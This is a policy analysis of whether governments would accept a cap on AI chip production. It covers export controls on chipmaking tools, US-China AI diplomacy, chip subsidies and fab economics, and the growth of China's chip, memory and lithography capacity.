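The best evidence on how governments might consent to a cap comes from controls on sales of chipmaking tools to China. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). In October 2022 the United States barred American toolmakers from supplying China's advanced factories. It then needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar controls, because their companies could otherwise have taken some of the lost sales.

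The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its export controls that July. The Netherlands began licensing ASML's more advanced DUV machines in September. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its rules.

In October 2023 the United States restricted two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, without waiting for Dutch consent, on the grounds that they contained American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to obtain licences in both countries. In September 2024 the Dutch government adopted the American wording and took over the licensing, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*. When the United States extended its controls on foreign-made tools that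 December, it exempted countries with equivalent rules, including the Netherlands and Japan.

The United States therefore mainly offered its allies autonomy rather than money. Allies that adopted strict controls could issue their own licences, while those that refused risked having Washington do it instead. This worked partly because the controls cost allied companies little. Chinese companies switched to machines that were still legal, buying more than $13 billion worth of DUV equipment between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. ASML could also sell its EUV machines to customers elsewhere. A production cap would leave companies no such alternative market, so the events of 2023 are weak evidence about whether the same governments would accept one.

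### The dispute over servicing

The Dutch have resisted more strongly now that Washington wants to restrict more of ASML's business. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking tools for China. The administration could extend that by up to 90 days. If diplomacy failed, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign equipment itself. The restrictions would cover repairs and software updates as well as new machines, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

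The Dutch foreign ministry calls the proposed US MATCH Act's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable". ASML's chief financial officer has warned that a full servicing ban could reduce the company's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17% (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). On 2025 sales, the lost revenue would be nearly €5 billion, several times the $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service income that people usually cite. The loss may be larger because Chinese factories would also stop buying machines that nobody could maintain.

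ASML also risks punishment from China. Under decrees that Beijing issued in 2026, a company that breaks a contract because of another country's sanctions could face severe penalties, according to IO+. After the Dutch government took control of decisions at the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, China retaliated by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in China, and European carmakers ran short of parts.

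In late November 2026 the outcome was still open. The Dutch foreign minister said during a visit to Beijing that his government was focused on preventing the bill from passing, while its sponsors expected to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Zhang.

The Dutch objections concern who makes the decision and who loses money, and a worldwide cap could address both better than the MATCH Act does. The Netherlands says it prefers voluntary cooperation among many countries. Critics of the bill complain that ASML would lose its Chinese business while Nvidia is allowed to sell advanced chips to China if it gives the US government a quarter of the proceeds. A cap that restricted Nvidia as tightly as ASML would remove that complaint. If China also signed, the risk of Chinese retaliation would largely disappear.

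### The United States and its talks with China

The American government is the main obstacle to such a cap. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. None of the meetings produced an agreement to limit AI development or chips.

In September the United States and China set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical wording from both governments, but the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Trump told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the country led China by at least a year and that he would "rather not integrate", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

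Trump's language softened after the November meeting. He said he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details or timetable. In the same briefing, he promised to keep pushing for more American data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Around the same time, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

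Chips caused friction at the Shenzhen summit, and the two sides reached no agreement on them. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips.

Beijing has its own reasons to distrust a slowdown. After the heads of American AI companies called for a slower pace in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused them of spreading "threat narratives". State media described the idea as an attempt to contain China and preserve American dominance, according to The Insider, a Russian news outlet citing the Washington Post. Xi also says AI must always remain under human control, and in November he called for closer coordination on its risks (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued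 efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). These statements are compatible with a cap but do not commit China to one.

Bharath Reddy, a researcher at India's Takshashila Institution, argues in the Indian Express article *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* that each country fears its own restraint would help the other. He expects them to make progress on narrower measures, starting with crisis communication and possibly moving on to shared safety tests and identity checks for users of dangerous models.

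A binding cap seems unlikely while Trump is president, unless a serious AI accident changes his view. The chip legislation with the strongest bipartisan support aims to slow only China. American politics could still change, however. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and one Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

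### Pax Silica and the push for more supply

The United States already has a chip alliance, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and energy for AI. That purpose is nearly the opposite of capping chip production. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg presented the alliance as part of winning the AI race. The countries that signed the original *Pax Silica Declaration* said they expected AI to bring "historic opportunity" and more demand for energy and minerals.

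On 15 November 2026 ten countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, signed a further declaration in San Francisco. They agreed on a common description of the technologies they want to protect, which covers components and the means of producing them. They also planned five working groups on subjects such as supply chains, security and "pro-innovation policy frameworks". The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) calls for "diversified and trusted supply chains" but sets no limit on output.

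Taiwan and the Netherlands did not join the Pax Silica alliance at the San Francisco signing. The Netherlands joined in June 2026, and Taiwan has a separate economic security agreement with Washington, according to Investing News Network's *Pax Silica* (2026). In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts Taiwan among the participants and notes that critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

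If the alliance succeeds in spreading production among more countries, a future cap will need more governments to consent and more factories to inspect. But some of its work could help. The signatories plan to share information about weak points in their supply chains, Business Today reports, and Panama is testing digital credentials to speed shipments of AI hardware through customs. Regulators could use similar records to track chips and memory. However, the alliance excludes China, so it could not negotiate the agreement that a worldwide cap would require.

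### Possible bargains

Compensation for ASML's lost profit could secure Dutch consent. If ASML lost €11 billion in sales in 2028 and would have earned an operating margin of about 35% on them, it would lose just under €4 billion in profit. That is a large sum for the Netherlands, but it is small for the AI industry and could be covered by a fee on each chip made under the cap. Compensating American chip designers and their shareholders in the same way would be far more expensive.

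Existing producers might also do well under a cap without compensation. A cap that gave licences to existing factories would protect them from new competitors and let them charge more for each chip or memory stack. Japan accepted a similar limit in 1981, when it restrained car exports to the United States to avoid harsher measures, and its carmakers raised their prices. Samsung and SK Hynix would be well placed to do the same, though their gain would depend on who kept the extra profit.

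The supplier countries could also ask for chips. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and smaller countries compete for the rest. In October 2025 Nvidia announced it would supply more than 260,000 Blackwell chips to South Korea's government and companies. Those chips equal about 650,000 H100s, or 1.6% of a year's output at the third-quarter 2026 rate. Guaranteeing Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands 2% each would take only 8% of a cap set at that rate. The guarantee would also give them a reason to keep the agreement, since they might get less in an open market.

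Taiwan would want security more than chips. The United States could promise arms deliveries, a fixed share of production for the island and an end to tariff threats against TSMC. Taiwan would have reason to doubt such promises. American law does not require the United States to defend Taiwan, and according to China's account of the November summit, Trump told Xi that he does not support Taiwanese independence. Taiwan could check a guaranteed share of production, written into an agreement that China had also signed, more easily than a promise of military help.

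None of these offers addresses the American fear of losing ground to China. To accept a cap, the United States would need evidence that inspectors could hold Chinese factories to the same limit, and China would need a share of the world's chips large enough that the cap did not make the American lead permanent. If the two could agree, the supplier countries would find it hard to refuse, since the United States can already restrict much of their trade through its export rules. The supplier countries have no comparable way to make the United States accept a cap.

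## Chip subsidies that pull against a cap

Most of the governments that would have to agree to a production cap are paying companies to build more chip factories. A factory costs billions of dollars and has to run at fairly high capacity to pay for itself, so each new one gives its owner, and often the government that helped fund it, a reason to oppose limits on output.

### What governments pay

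The table's American figures come from the Cato Institute's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, and the Chinese and Korean figures come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *China backs chipmakers as 'one team,' while Korean firms go it alone*. The European target comes from Clubic's *Puces électroniques, commandes publiques, usines accélérées… La nouvelle stratégie industrielle de l’Europe*, and the Indian budget comes from The Indian Express's *Cabinet approves Semiconductor Mission 2.0 with Rs 1.27 lakh crore outlay*. For Japan, the table covers only Rapidus, a company founded to make 2 nm chips. Those figures come from Jiji Press's *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus* and *Japan Govt to Invest 400 B. Yen More in Rapidus*.

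| Government | Main support | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $39 billion in grants and loans, plus a 35% tax credit | companies have reported at least $14.7 billion in credits |
| European Union | target of €43 billion, public and private, in the 2023 Chips Act | revised act proposed in June, still in negotiation |
| Japan (Rapidus) | ¥2.4 trillion in research aid, ¥250 billion in shares | ¥400 billion more in shares planned by fiscal 2029 |
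| South Korea | 17 trillion won in cheap loans, 1.1 trillion won fund | companies to pay for most of a 622 trillion won factory cluster |
| India | 1.27 trillion rupees over six years (about $15 billion at 2024 exchange rates) | first large fab under construction |
| China | 686.7 billion yuan ($97 billion) in three national funds | third and largest fund raised in 2024 |

Companies often receive much less than governments announce. In 2024, the United States awarded Intel up to $7.86 billion in grants, to be paid as Intel met milestones. It had paid $2.2 billion by August 2025. Germany promised Intel €9.9 billion for a factory in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled the project.

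International comparisons can also mislead. Estimates by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Kearney, cited in Business Standard's *With $20 bn semiconductor push in the works*, put China's support at $94.9 billion and America's at $52 billion. The American figure leaves out the tax credit, which Cato says could cost more than $70 billion under current law. The Chinese figure is close to the combined size of the three national funds, so it probably leaves out most local support.

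The American credit could continue to fund new factories long after a cap began. Companies must start construction by 31 December 2026, but then have up to ten years to bring the factory into service. According to Holland & Knight's *Section 48D Deadline Is Near*, a company can meet the deadline without starting physical work if it pays or incurs 5% of the cost by then and keeps the project moving afterwards. The chair of the Senate Finance Committee and its senior Democrat want to extend the credit. Cato estimates that making it permanent could cost $125 billion to $325 billion over ten years.

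Governments are also becoming shareholders. In August 2025 the United States took about 10% of Intel. Sims's *US government takes 10% stake in Intel* gives the price as $11.1 billion, while Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA va deveni acționar în patru companii private* gives $8.9 billion. The larger figure includes the $2.2 billion that Intel had already received. China has done this for longer. Its national funds buy shares in chipmakers, and the city of Hefei financed about 80% of memory maker CXMT's first project.

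### How subsidies work against a limit

Subsidies make it cheaper to add capacity. Building a chip factory in the United States costs at least 30% more than in Taiwan or South Korea, according to Tech Times' *Chip Industry Presses Congress to Extend the Tax Credit* (2026). A factory that costs $10 billion in Taiwan would cost at least $13 billion in the United States. A 35% credit on the full $13 billion would cut the cost to about $8.5 billion, less than the price in Taiwan before any Taiwanese tax breaks.

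Cato, a libertarian think tank that opposes the credit, argues that most of this investment would have happened anyway. It cites a study of CHIPS Act grants which found that, of the money the researcher could match to projects, 65% went to projects announced before the law passed. TSMC announced its Arizona factory in 2020. This is good evidence that the subsidies did not start the building boom, but companies may have built more, or chosen America over Asia, because they expected help. If Cato is right, the subsidies have added less to world capacity than their cost suggests and have mainly affected where companies build.

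Location matters for a cap too, because each new site needs its own inspectors, and a site in a new country gives another government a chip industry to protect. Japan now has less to lose from a cap than the other main supplier countries, but if Rapidus succeeds, Japan will make the kind of logic chip that a cap restricts.

Some subsidies increase the supply of chipmaking machines. In May 2026 the European Commission approved €222 million in German aid for a Zeiss factory that will make optics for EUV machines, Clubic reports. More optics would help ASML make more of the machines.

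Subsidies also strengthen the lobby against limits. Chipmakers already campaign together to keep the American tax credit. The Semiconductor Industry Association and 17 other trade groups wrote to Congress in May 2026, and Read's *SEMI Brings Semiconductor Industry Tax Leaders to Capitol Hill* describes a similar effort by SEMI, another industry association. The same groups could lobby against a cap, and members of Congress with new factories in their districts would have their own reasons to listen.

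### What half load does to the cost of a wafer

Most of a fab's costs stay the same however many wafers it processes. The largest is depreciation, the purchase price of buildings and machines spread over the years they are used. In recent years, TSMC's depreciation has equalled roughly half of its cost of sales. A fab also has to pay its engineers and run its clean rooms when orders are low, though it spends less on blank wafers and chemicals.

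Suppose a fab can process 500,000 wafers a year and costs $20 billion, which its owner writes off evenly over five years. Depreciation is then $4 billion a year. Suppose also that staff, maintenance and other fixed costs add $1 billion a year, and that materials cost $3,000 per wafer.

| Cost per wafer | Full load | Half load |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and machines | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| Other fixed costs | $2,000 | $4,000 |
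| Materials | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | $13,000 | $23,000 |
| Total if a 35% credit covers part of the building cost | $10,200 | $17,400 |

At $20,000 a wafer, the price Epoch AI assumes for TSMC's 3 nm process, the fab's owner earns $3.5 billion a year at full capacity and loses $750 million at half capacity. The fab breaks even at about 59% of capacity. The owner would still keep it open at half capacity, because each wafer brings in $17,000 more than its materials cost. That margin also gives the owner of a half-empty fab a strong incentive to seek a larger allowance or to cheat on the cap.

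The credit lowers the break-even point to about 42%, so a subsidised fab can survive a cap more easily than an unsubsidised one. But the credit doesn't change the $17,000 the owner gains from each extra wafer, so it doesn't reduce the incentive to produce more.

Loans have a different effect, because a company must repay them no matter how few wafers it sells. Japanese banks plan to lend Rapidus about ¥2 trillion, and the government will guarantee around 80% of it. If a cap left Rapidus unable to repay, the government could owe the banks up to ¥1.6 trillion, or about $10 billion. That risk would give Japan's finance ministry its own reason to oppose the cap.

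Most logic fabs would probably stay more than half full under a cap. Forecasts of AI's share of 3 nm output in 2026 range from 36% to just under 60%, so halving AI chip production would free 18% to 30% of 3 nm capacity. Even if no other customer took that capacity, the fab in the example would run at 70% or more and still make a profit. TSMC's packaging lines would lose a larger share of their business because they serve mostly AI chips, and memory makers' losses would fall between those of the logic fabs and the packaging lines.

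A cap would most hurt new logic fabs that companies built in expectation of AI demand. An owner without other customers would lose money from the start.

### How much of the new capacity is for AI

Most subsidised factories make ordinary chips. India's first large fab, which Tata is building in Gujarat, will process 50,000 wafers a month at 28 to 110 nm, far too coarse for a competitive AI accelerator. In the United States, Intel, Texas Instruments, the power-chip maker Wolfspeed and the toolmaker Applied Materials account for 90% of the credits that Cato could trace, and none of them mainly makes AI accelerators.

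But the companies whose credits Cato could not trace matter more for AI. TSMC and Micron combine the credit with other subsidies in their accounts, and Samsung and SK Hynix don't file accounts with the American regulator. Cato thinks the missing credits are worth at least as much as the reported ones. TSMC's Arizona site, which already makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, could qualify for about $16 billion. SK Hynix plans to make HBM in Indiana. So ordinary chips probably account for most of the subsidised factories, but not necessarily most of the money.

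Newer programmes are more clearly aimed at AI. The European Union's first Chips Act was meant to raise its share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The share rose only from 8.9% in 2021 to 10.5% in 2025, and EU auditors expect 11.7% in 2030, according to Alliancy's *Le Chips Act 2.0 veut relancer une ambition européenne*. The proposed revision, Chips Act 2.0, has "a particular focus on AI-related chips", according to Evertiq's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act* (2026). An internal Commission document put the investment needed by 2035 at €120 billion, including €30 billion for an advanced chip factory. The Commission still has to discuss financing with member states. In July 2026 the US Department of Commerce announced plans to spend $874 million on research into AI memory, packaging and optical links.

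### Conditions that governments already attach

The CHIPS Act already limits what subsidised companies may build. For ten years after an award, a recipient may not materially expand advanced chipmaking in China or a few other countries. The Commerce Department's 2023 rule defines this as adding clean rooms or other space that raises a factory's capacity by more than 5%. A company that breaks the rule may have to repay the whole award, and the tax credit has a similar repayment clause. The restriction covers capacity in those countries, not output, but Congress could enforce a cap the same way, by requiring a company that exceeded its allowance of AI chips to return the credit.

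Repayment alone would not be enough to deter a breach. TSMC's American grant is worth up to $6.6 billion, compared with a net profit of $55.2 billion in 2025. If a breach were profitable enough, TSMC could return the money and continue.

The Commerce Department also required companies that received grants of more than $150 million to return part of any profit far above their forecasts, up to 75% of the grant. Such a profit-sharing clause could recover some of the extra profit that chipmakers might earn under a cap. However, when the government took its stake in Intel, it dropped the profit-sharing and repayment terms on the $2.2 billion it had already paid. A government could drop conditions on output in the same way if it wanted to save a company in trouble.

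Owning shares in a chipmaker often gives a government limited control over it. The American stake in Intel comes without a board seat, and the Commerce Department holds nonvoting shares in companies that receive its newer research awards. Japan has more power over Rapidus because it holds a "golden share" that lets it veto major decisions, according to Tech Times' *Rapidus Gets ¥150B as Japan Shifts From Chip Subsidies to Direct Ownership* (2026). Japan could probably use the veto to block an expansion, but it has hundreds of billions of yen in the company and would lose money by doing so.

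### Ways to reconcile subsidies with a cap

The easiest option is to add output conditions to money that governments have not yet promised. If Congress extends the American credit, it could require new AI chip, HBM and packaging lines to hold a production licence before they qualify. India releases support in proportion to what the company itself has invested, according to The New Indian Express' *Cabinet approves Rs 1.27 lakh crore for Semicon India 2.0*. A government that pays this way can stop partway through a project if the company breaks its terms. Changing existing awards is harder because the company usually has to agree.

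Governments could also pay owners to leave capacity idle, as they have done with farmland. In 1933, the United States began paying farmers to plant less land. From the early 1990s, the European Union required large grain farmers to leave part of their land unplanted, initially 15%, in return for payments. Farmers tended to idle their worst fields and farm the others more intensively, so harvests fell by less than the planted area. The EU suspended the requirement for the 2008 harvest, when grain was scarce and prices were high.

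A chipmaker could similarly idle its oldest line and run more wafers through the others. Governments should therefore pay chipmakers to keep specific lines sealed, and still limit total output. They should not pay for capacity that a company starts building after negotiations begin, or companies would build factories just to be paid for leaving them idle.

In the earlier example, covering the fixed costs of the idle half of the fab would take $2.5 billion a year, and replacing all the lost income would take $4.25 billion. A fee on AI chips could pay for this. If the other half made only H100-sized dies, at 44 good ones per wafer, it would produce 11 million a year, so a fee of about $230 per die would raise the $2.5 billion. The fee would add roughly $450, or less than 2%, to the price of a two-die B200.

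The main problem with idle capacity is the short breakout time, since a fab in working order can restart quickly. Paying companies to keep lines idle makes sense if governments expect to raise the cap again within a few years. For a lasting cap, governments would do better to pay companies to convert or dismantle the lines.

The remaining option is to redirect the money to other kinds of chips. In October 2026 the Commerce Department changed an existing award to the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries, moving up to $955 million into silicon photonics, silicon-germanium chips and advanced packaging, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Plans $389M CHIPS R&D Awards for Power Chips*. This shows that a government and a company can agree to change what a subsidy funds. But photonics and advanced packaging are also useful for AI systems, so this change may have shifted money toward AI.

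A regulator who wanted subsidies to support the cap would have to choose carefully which chips to fund. A fab that switched from AI accelerators to phone processors could easily switch back. Subsidizing 28 nm car chips would be much safer, because a factory equipped only for those would need years of rebuilding before it could make advanced AI chips.

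## Whether Chinese chipmaking would undermine a cap

China is trying to build a complete supply chain for AI chips, including its own memory, packaging and lithography machines. If China stayed outside a cap, its output could keep growing while everyone else's stayed flat. Chinese companies made only about 3% of the world's new AI computing power in 2026, so they could not undermine a cap quickly. But if their output doubled every year, they could overtake the rest of the world in the early 2030s.

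### Logic wafers and yields

SMIC is the only Chinese company that mass-produces logic chips at about 7 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Its smaller rival Hua Hong may reach several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

Estimates of China's advanced chipmaking capacity differ by more than a factor of two. Sources cited by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei early in 2026 put it below 20,000 wafers, apparently per month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), forecast 45,000 a month at SMIC alone by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The estimates probably differ partly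 because Nikkei's sources were describing output, whereas SemiAnalysis counts capacity, including new lines that may not yet run at full speed. Factories linked to Huawei add more uncertainty. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that three were under construction and could together surpass SMIC's output on comparable lines, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs.

Nikkei's sources also said China wanted to reach 100,000 advanced wafers within one to two years, and some mentioned another 500,000 by 2030. Export controls on chipmaking machines make these targets hard to meet.

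Low yields reduce the number of working chips from each wafer. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work, but with the same density of defects, only about 12% of 800 mm² dies would. This probably explains why Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm², while its predecessor, the 910C, has two of about 665 mm². In Epoch AI's example, the change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%.

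A wafer would then hold about 50 good dies, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. Each Ascend 950 has half the computing power of an H100, so the wafer would supply about 13 H100-equivalents, compared with 44 from a wafer of H100s at a 70% yield. Even so, making 1.5 million Ascend 950s a year would take only about 5,000 wafers a month, a quarter of Nikkei's upper figure.

*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) treats SMIC's wafers as the main constraint. That may be true for smaller designers, which have to compete with Huawei and phone processors for SMIC's capacity. Memory is probably the tighter limit for Huawei.

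### Printing fine features without EUV

The best DUV machines put water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion, and can print lines about 80 nm apart in one exposure. The finest layers of a 7 nm chip need lines about 40 nm apart. A factory can split such a layer between two masks, printing every other line with one and the remaining lines with the other. It can also print one set of lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines. This leaves two thin lines in place of each original, at half the spacing.

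Repeating the coating step halves the spacing again. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, says it uses this quadruple version in its newest process. The method suits the regular grid of a memory chip better than the irregular circuits of a processor, which need extra masks to cut the lines in the right places.

Extra exposures take up machine time. A machine that can expose 200 wafers an hour completes 6.7 wafers an hour if each needs 30 exposures, and 3.3 if each needs 60. Every exposure also has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. If each extra exposure spoiled 1% of the dies, 30 extra exposures would spoil about a quarter. A Korean press report reposted in SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year* expected SMIC's 5 nm process to have a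 yield of around 30% and prices 50% above TSMC's.

SMIC's mass production still depends on ASML's lithography machines, though China has begun making its own. A state-owned company in Shanghai plans to deliver five immersion machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, while ASML plans to ship around 130 in 2026 alone, according to *Конкурент ASML* on the Ukrainian site bin.ua. *Osigurač, ne proboj* (Bug.hr, 2026) concludes that the Chinese machines are insurance against losing ASML's support, and these delivery plans fit that conclusion.

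Still, 25 machines could matter for AI chips. At 3.3 wafers an hour each, they could finish 60,000 wafers a month if they never stopped. The real figure would be far lower, because the machines are slower and less reliable than ASML's and some will go to CXMT. They still contain critical foreign parts. The projection lens in a machine that SMIC has tested came from Zeiss, perhaps through the second-hand market, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*.

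Chinese EUV lithography is further away. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* summarises a December 2025 Reuters report about a prototype in Shenzhen. A team that included former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

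Later news suggests steady work but no breakthrough. In October 2026 the Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to the Russian-language report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Around the same time the Chinese company Landau Flint exhibited a prototype light source. One of its sources has an advertised power of just over 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). World Journal's *打破壟斷？中國國產EUV光源樣機現身 但落實應用還早* reports company staff as saying that even a low-power version was three to five years from volume production.

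A light source is only one part of the machine, so commercial EUV production in China before 2030 looks unlikely. Bug.hr cites an AI Futures Project estimate of the mid-2030s. (The Ukrainian article attaches that date to immersion DUV, which is hard to reconcile with the deliveries it describes.)

### Memory as the tighter limit

Huawei has relied heavily on foreign memory. Chinese companies acquired about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the final month, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

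CXMT is supposed to fill the gap. It plans to start limited production of HBM3E, which provides most of the world's HBM revenue, but only 20% to 30% of its chips meet the specification, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's product also performed more like the previous generation, according to the Reuters report carried by The Standard, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*.

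CXMT has a lot of ordinary memory capacity it could convert. It runs three factories of about 100,000 wafers a month each, and Morgan Stanley thinks its total could reach 500,000 by 2028, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to take until 2030 to reach 490,000. These forecasts were made within about a year of each other and differ by about two years, which is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of how slowly Chinese memory production will grow.

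A lack of money is unlikely to hold CXMT back. It earned a net profit of 54.4 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 and raised 66.6 billion yuan by listing its shares in July.

### Huawei's output

Estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 now mostly agree. Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 Ascend chips, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000. Patel and colleagues rejected a published figure of 200,000, partly because Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in violation of export controls.

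Forecasts for 2026 seem further apart. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei would make fewer than a million chips without more foreign HBM, whereas Epoch AI's median forecast is 1.5 million. They differ mainly because they count different sources of memory.

| Ascend chips in 2026 (Epoch AI) | Source of memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 of the 950PR | slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT |
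| 430,000 of the 910C | stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 of the 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| 80,000 of the 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to the 250,000 to 300,000 that Patel and colleagues predicted. Both may be too high, since Tom's Hardware reported in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume.

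Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes about 80% of China's domestic AI computing production to Huawei, so the national total is around 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or just under 3% of a year's world output at the third-quarter rate.

If Huawei can use only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. That estimate leaves out chips like the 950PR, which account for half of Huawei's production in 2026. These chips are poor at tasks that read memory constantly, such as generating long answers, but a cap should still count them. The 950PR's Total Processing Performance is about 8,000, well above the 4,800 threshold in American export rules.

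### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows the scale at which these chips are used. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, supported by 170 megawatts of power. Epoch AI puts this at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much heat the buildings could remove, and therefore how much electricity they could use. It then used Huawei's sales to infer that the buildings probably held about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. It checked its estimate of 286 megawatts for four buildings, one of them not yet running, against the capacity of the site's electrical substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts), according to Xataka's *China tiene la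 energía, pero no los chips*.

The three figures agree closely enough to show the site's scale, but not closely enough to enforce a quota. Images also can't show whether racks are empty. Epoch AI assumes that 76% of the rack space in the Horinger area is full, based on a published occupancy rate.

A teardown of a 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from South Korea. Much of Horinger's computing power therefore probably came from foreign parts, and Huawei would struggle to build a second site as quickly from Chinese parts alone. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. It also finds that the record for data centre computing power has been doubling every seven months. If that continued, Horinger would fall from 7% of the record to about 2%.

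The Horinger site is far behind but could still be dangerous. At the efficiency MIRI assumes, it could take about three and a half hours to complete a training run large enough to be banned under MIRI's treaty.

### The incentive to build at home

American restrictions have made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips. In June 2026 Chinese technology executives told Bloomberg Intelligence that they planned to spend 46% of their AI accelerator budgets on local chips over the next year, up from 30%.

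The American rule of November 2026 adds to that pressure by requiring a licence to rent large amounts of overseas computing power to Chinese customers. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected foreign cloud services to supply 2.8 million of the 8.8 million H100-equivalents available to China by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The rule puts that supply, nearly a third of the expected total, in doubt.

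Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the short-term effect of American restrictions a "total lockdown" but also "a huge boost" to domestic replacement, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Chinese AI companies already want more domestic chips than Huawei can supply, so stronger demand cannot quickly increase production of chips or HBM. But it does give Huawei, SMIC and CXMT more reliable customers and more money to expand. A coalition that refused to sell chips to China while capping its own output would strengthen the incentive to replace foreign chips with domestic ones.

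### China outside the cap

The time an outsider needs to catch up depends on its starting share of the capped output (s) and the factor by which its own output grows each year (g):

years to catch up = ln(1 ÷ s) ÷ ln(g)

If a producer outside the cap starts at 5% of the capped annual output and doubles its production every year, it matches the capped output in 4.3 years. If its production grows 1.4-fold a year, it takes about 9 years.

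The 5% case is close to a real possibility, since 1 million H100-equivalents made in China in 2028 would be 5% of a 20 million cap, which is half the present rate. The table shows when China's yearly output would match or exceed three possible caps on the rest of the world's output. The last column starts from an optimistic Epoch AI scenario, which assumes that China greatly expands its memory production and that Huawei makes 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 as a result.

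| Ceiling for other countries, H100-equivalents a year | 1 million in 2028, then 1.4-fold growth | 1 million in 2028, then doubling | 12–18 million in 2030, then doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million (keeps the world's stock constant) | 2035 | 2031 | 2030 |
| 20 million (half of present output) | 2037 | 2033 | 2031 |
| 40 million (present output) | 2039 | 2034 | 2032 |

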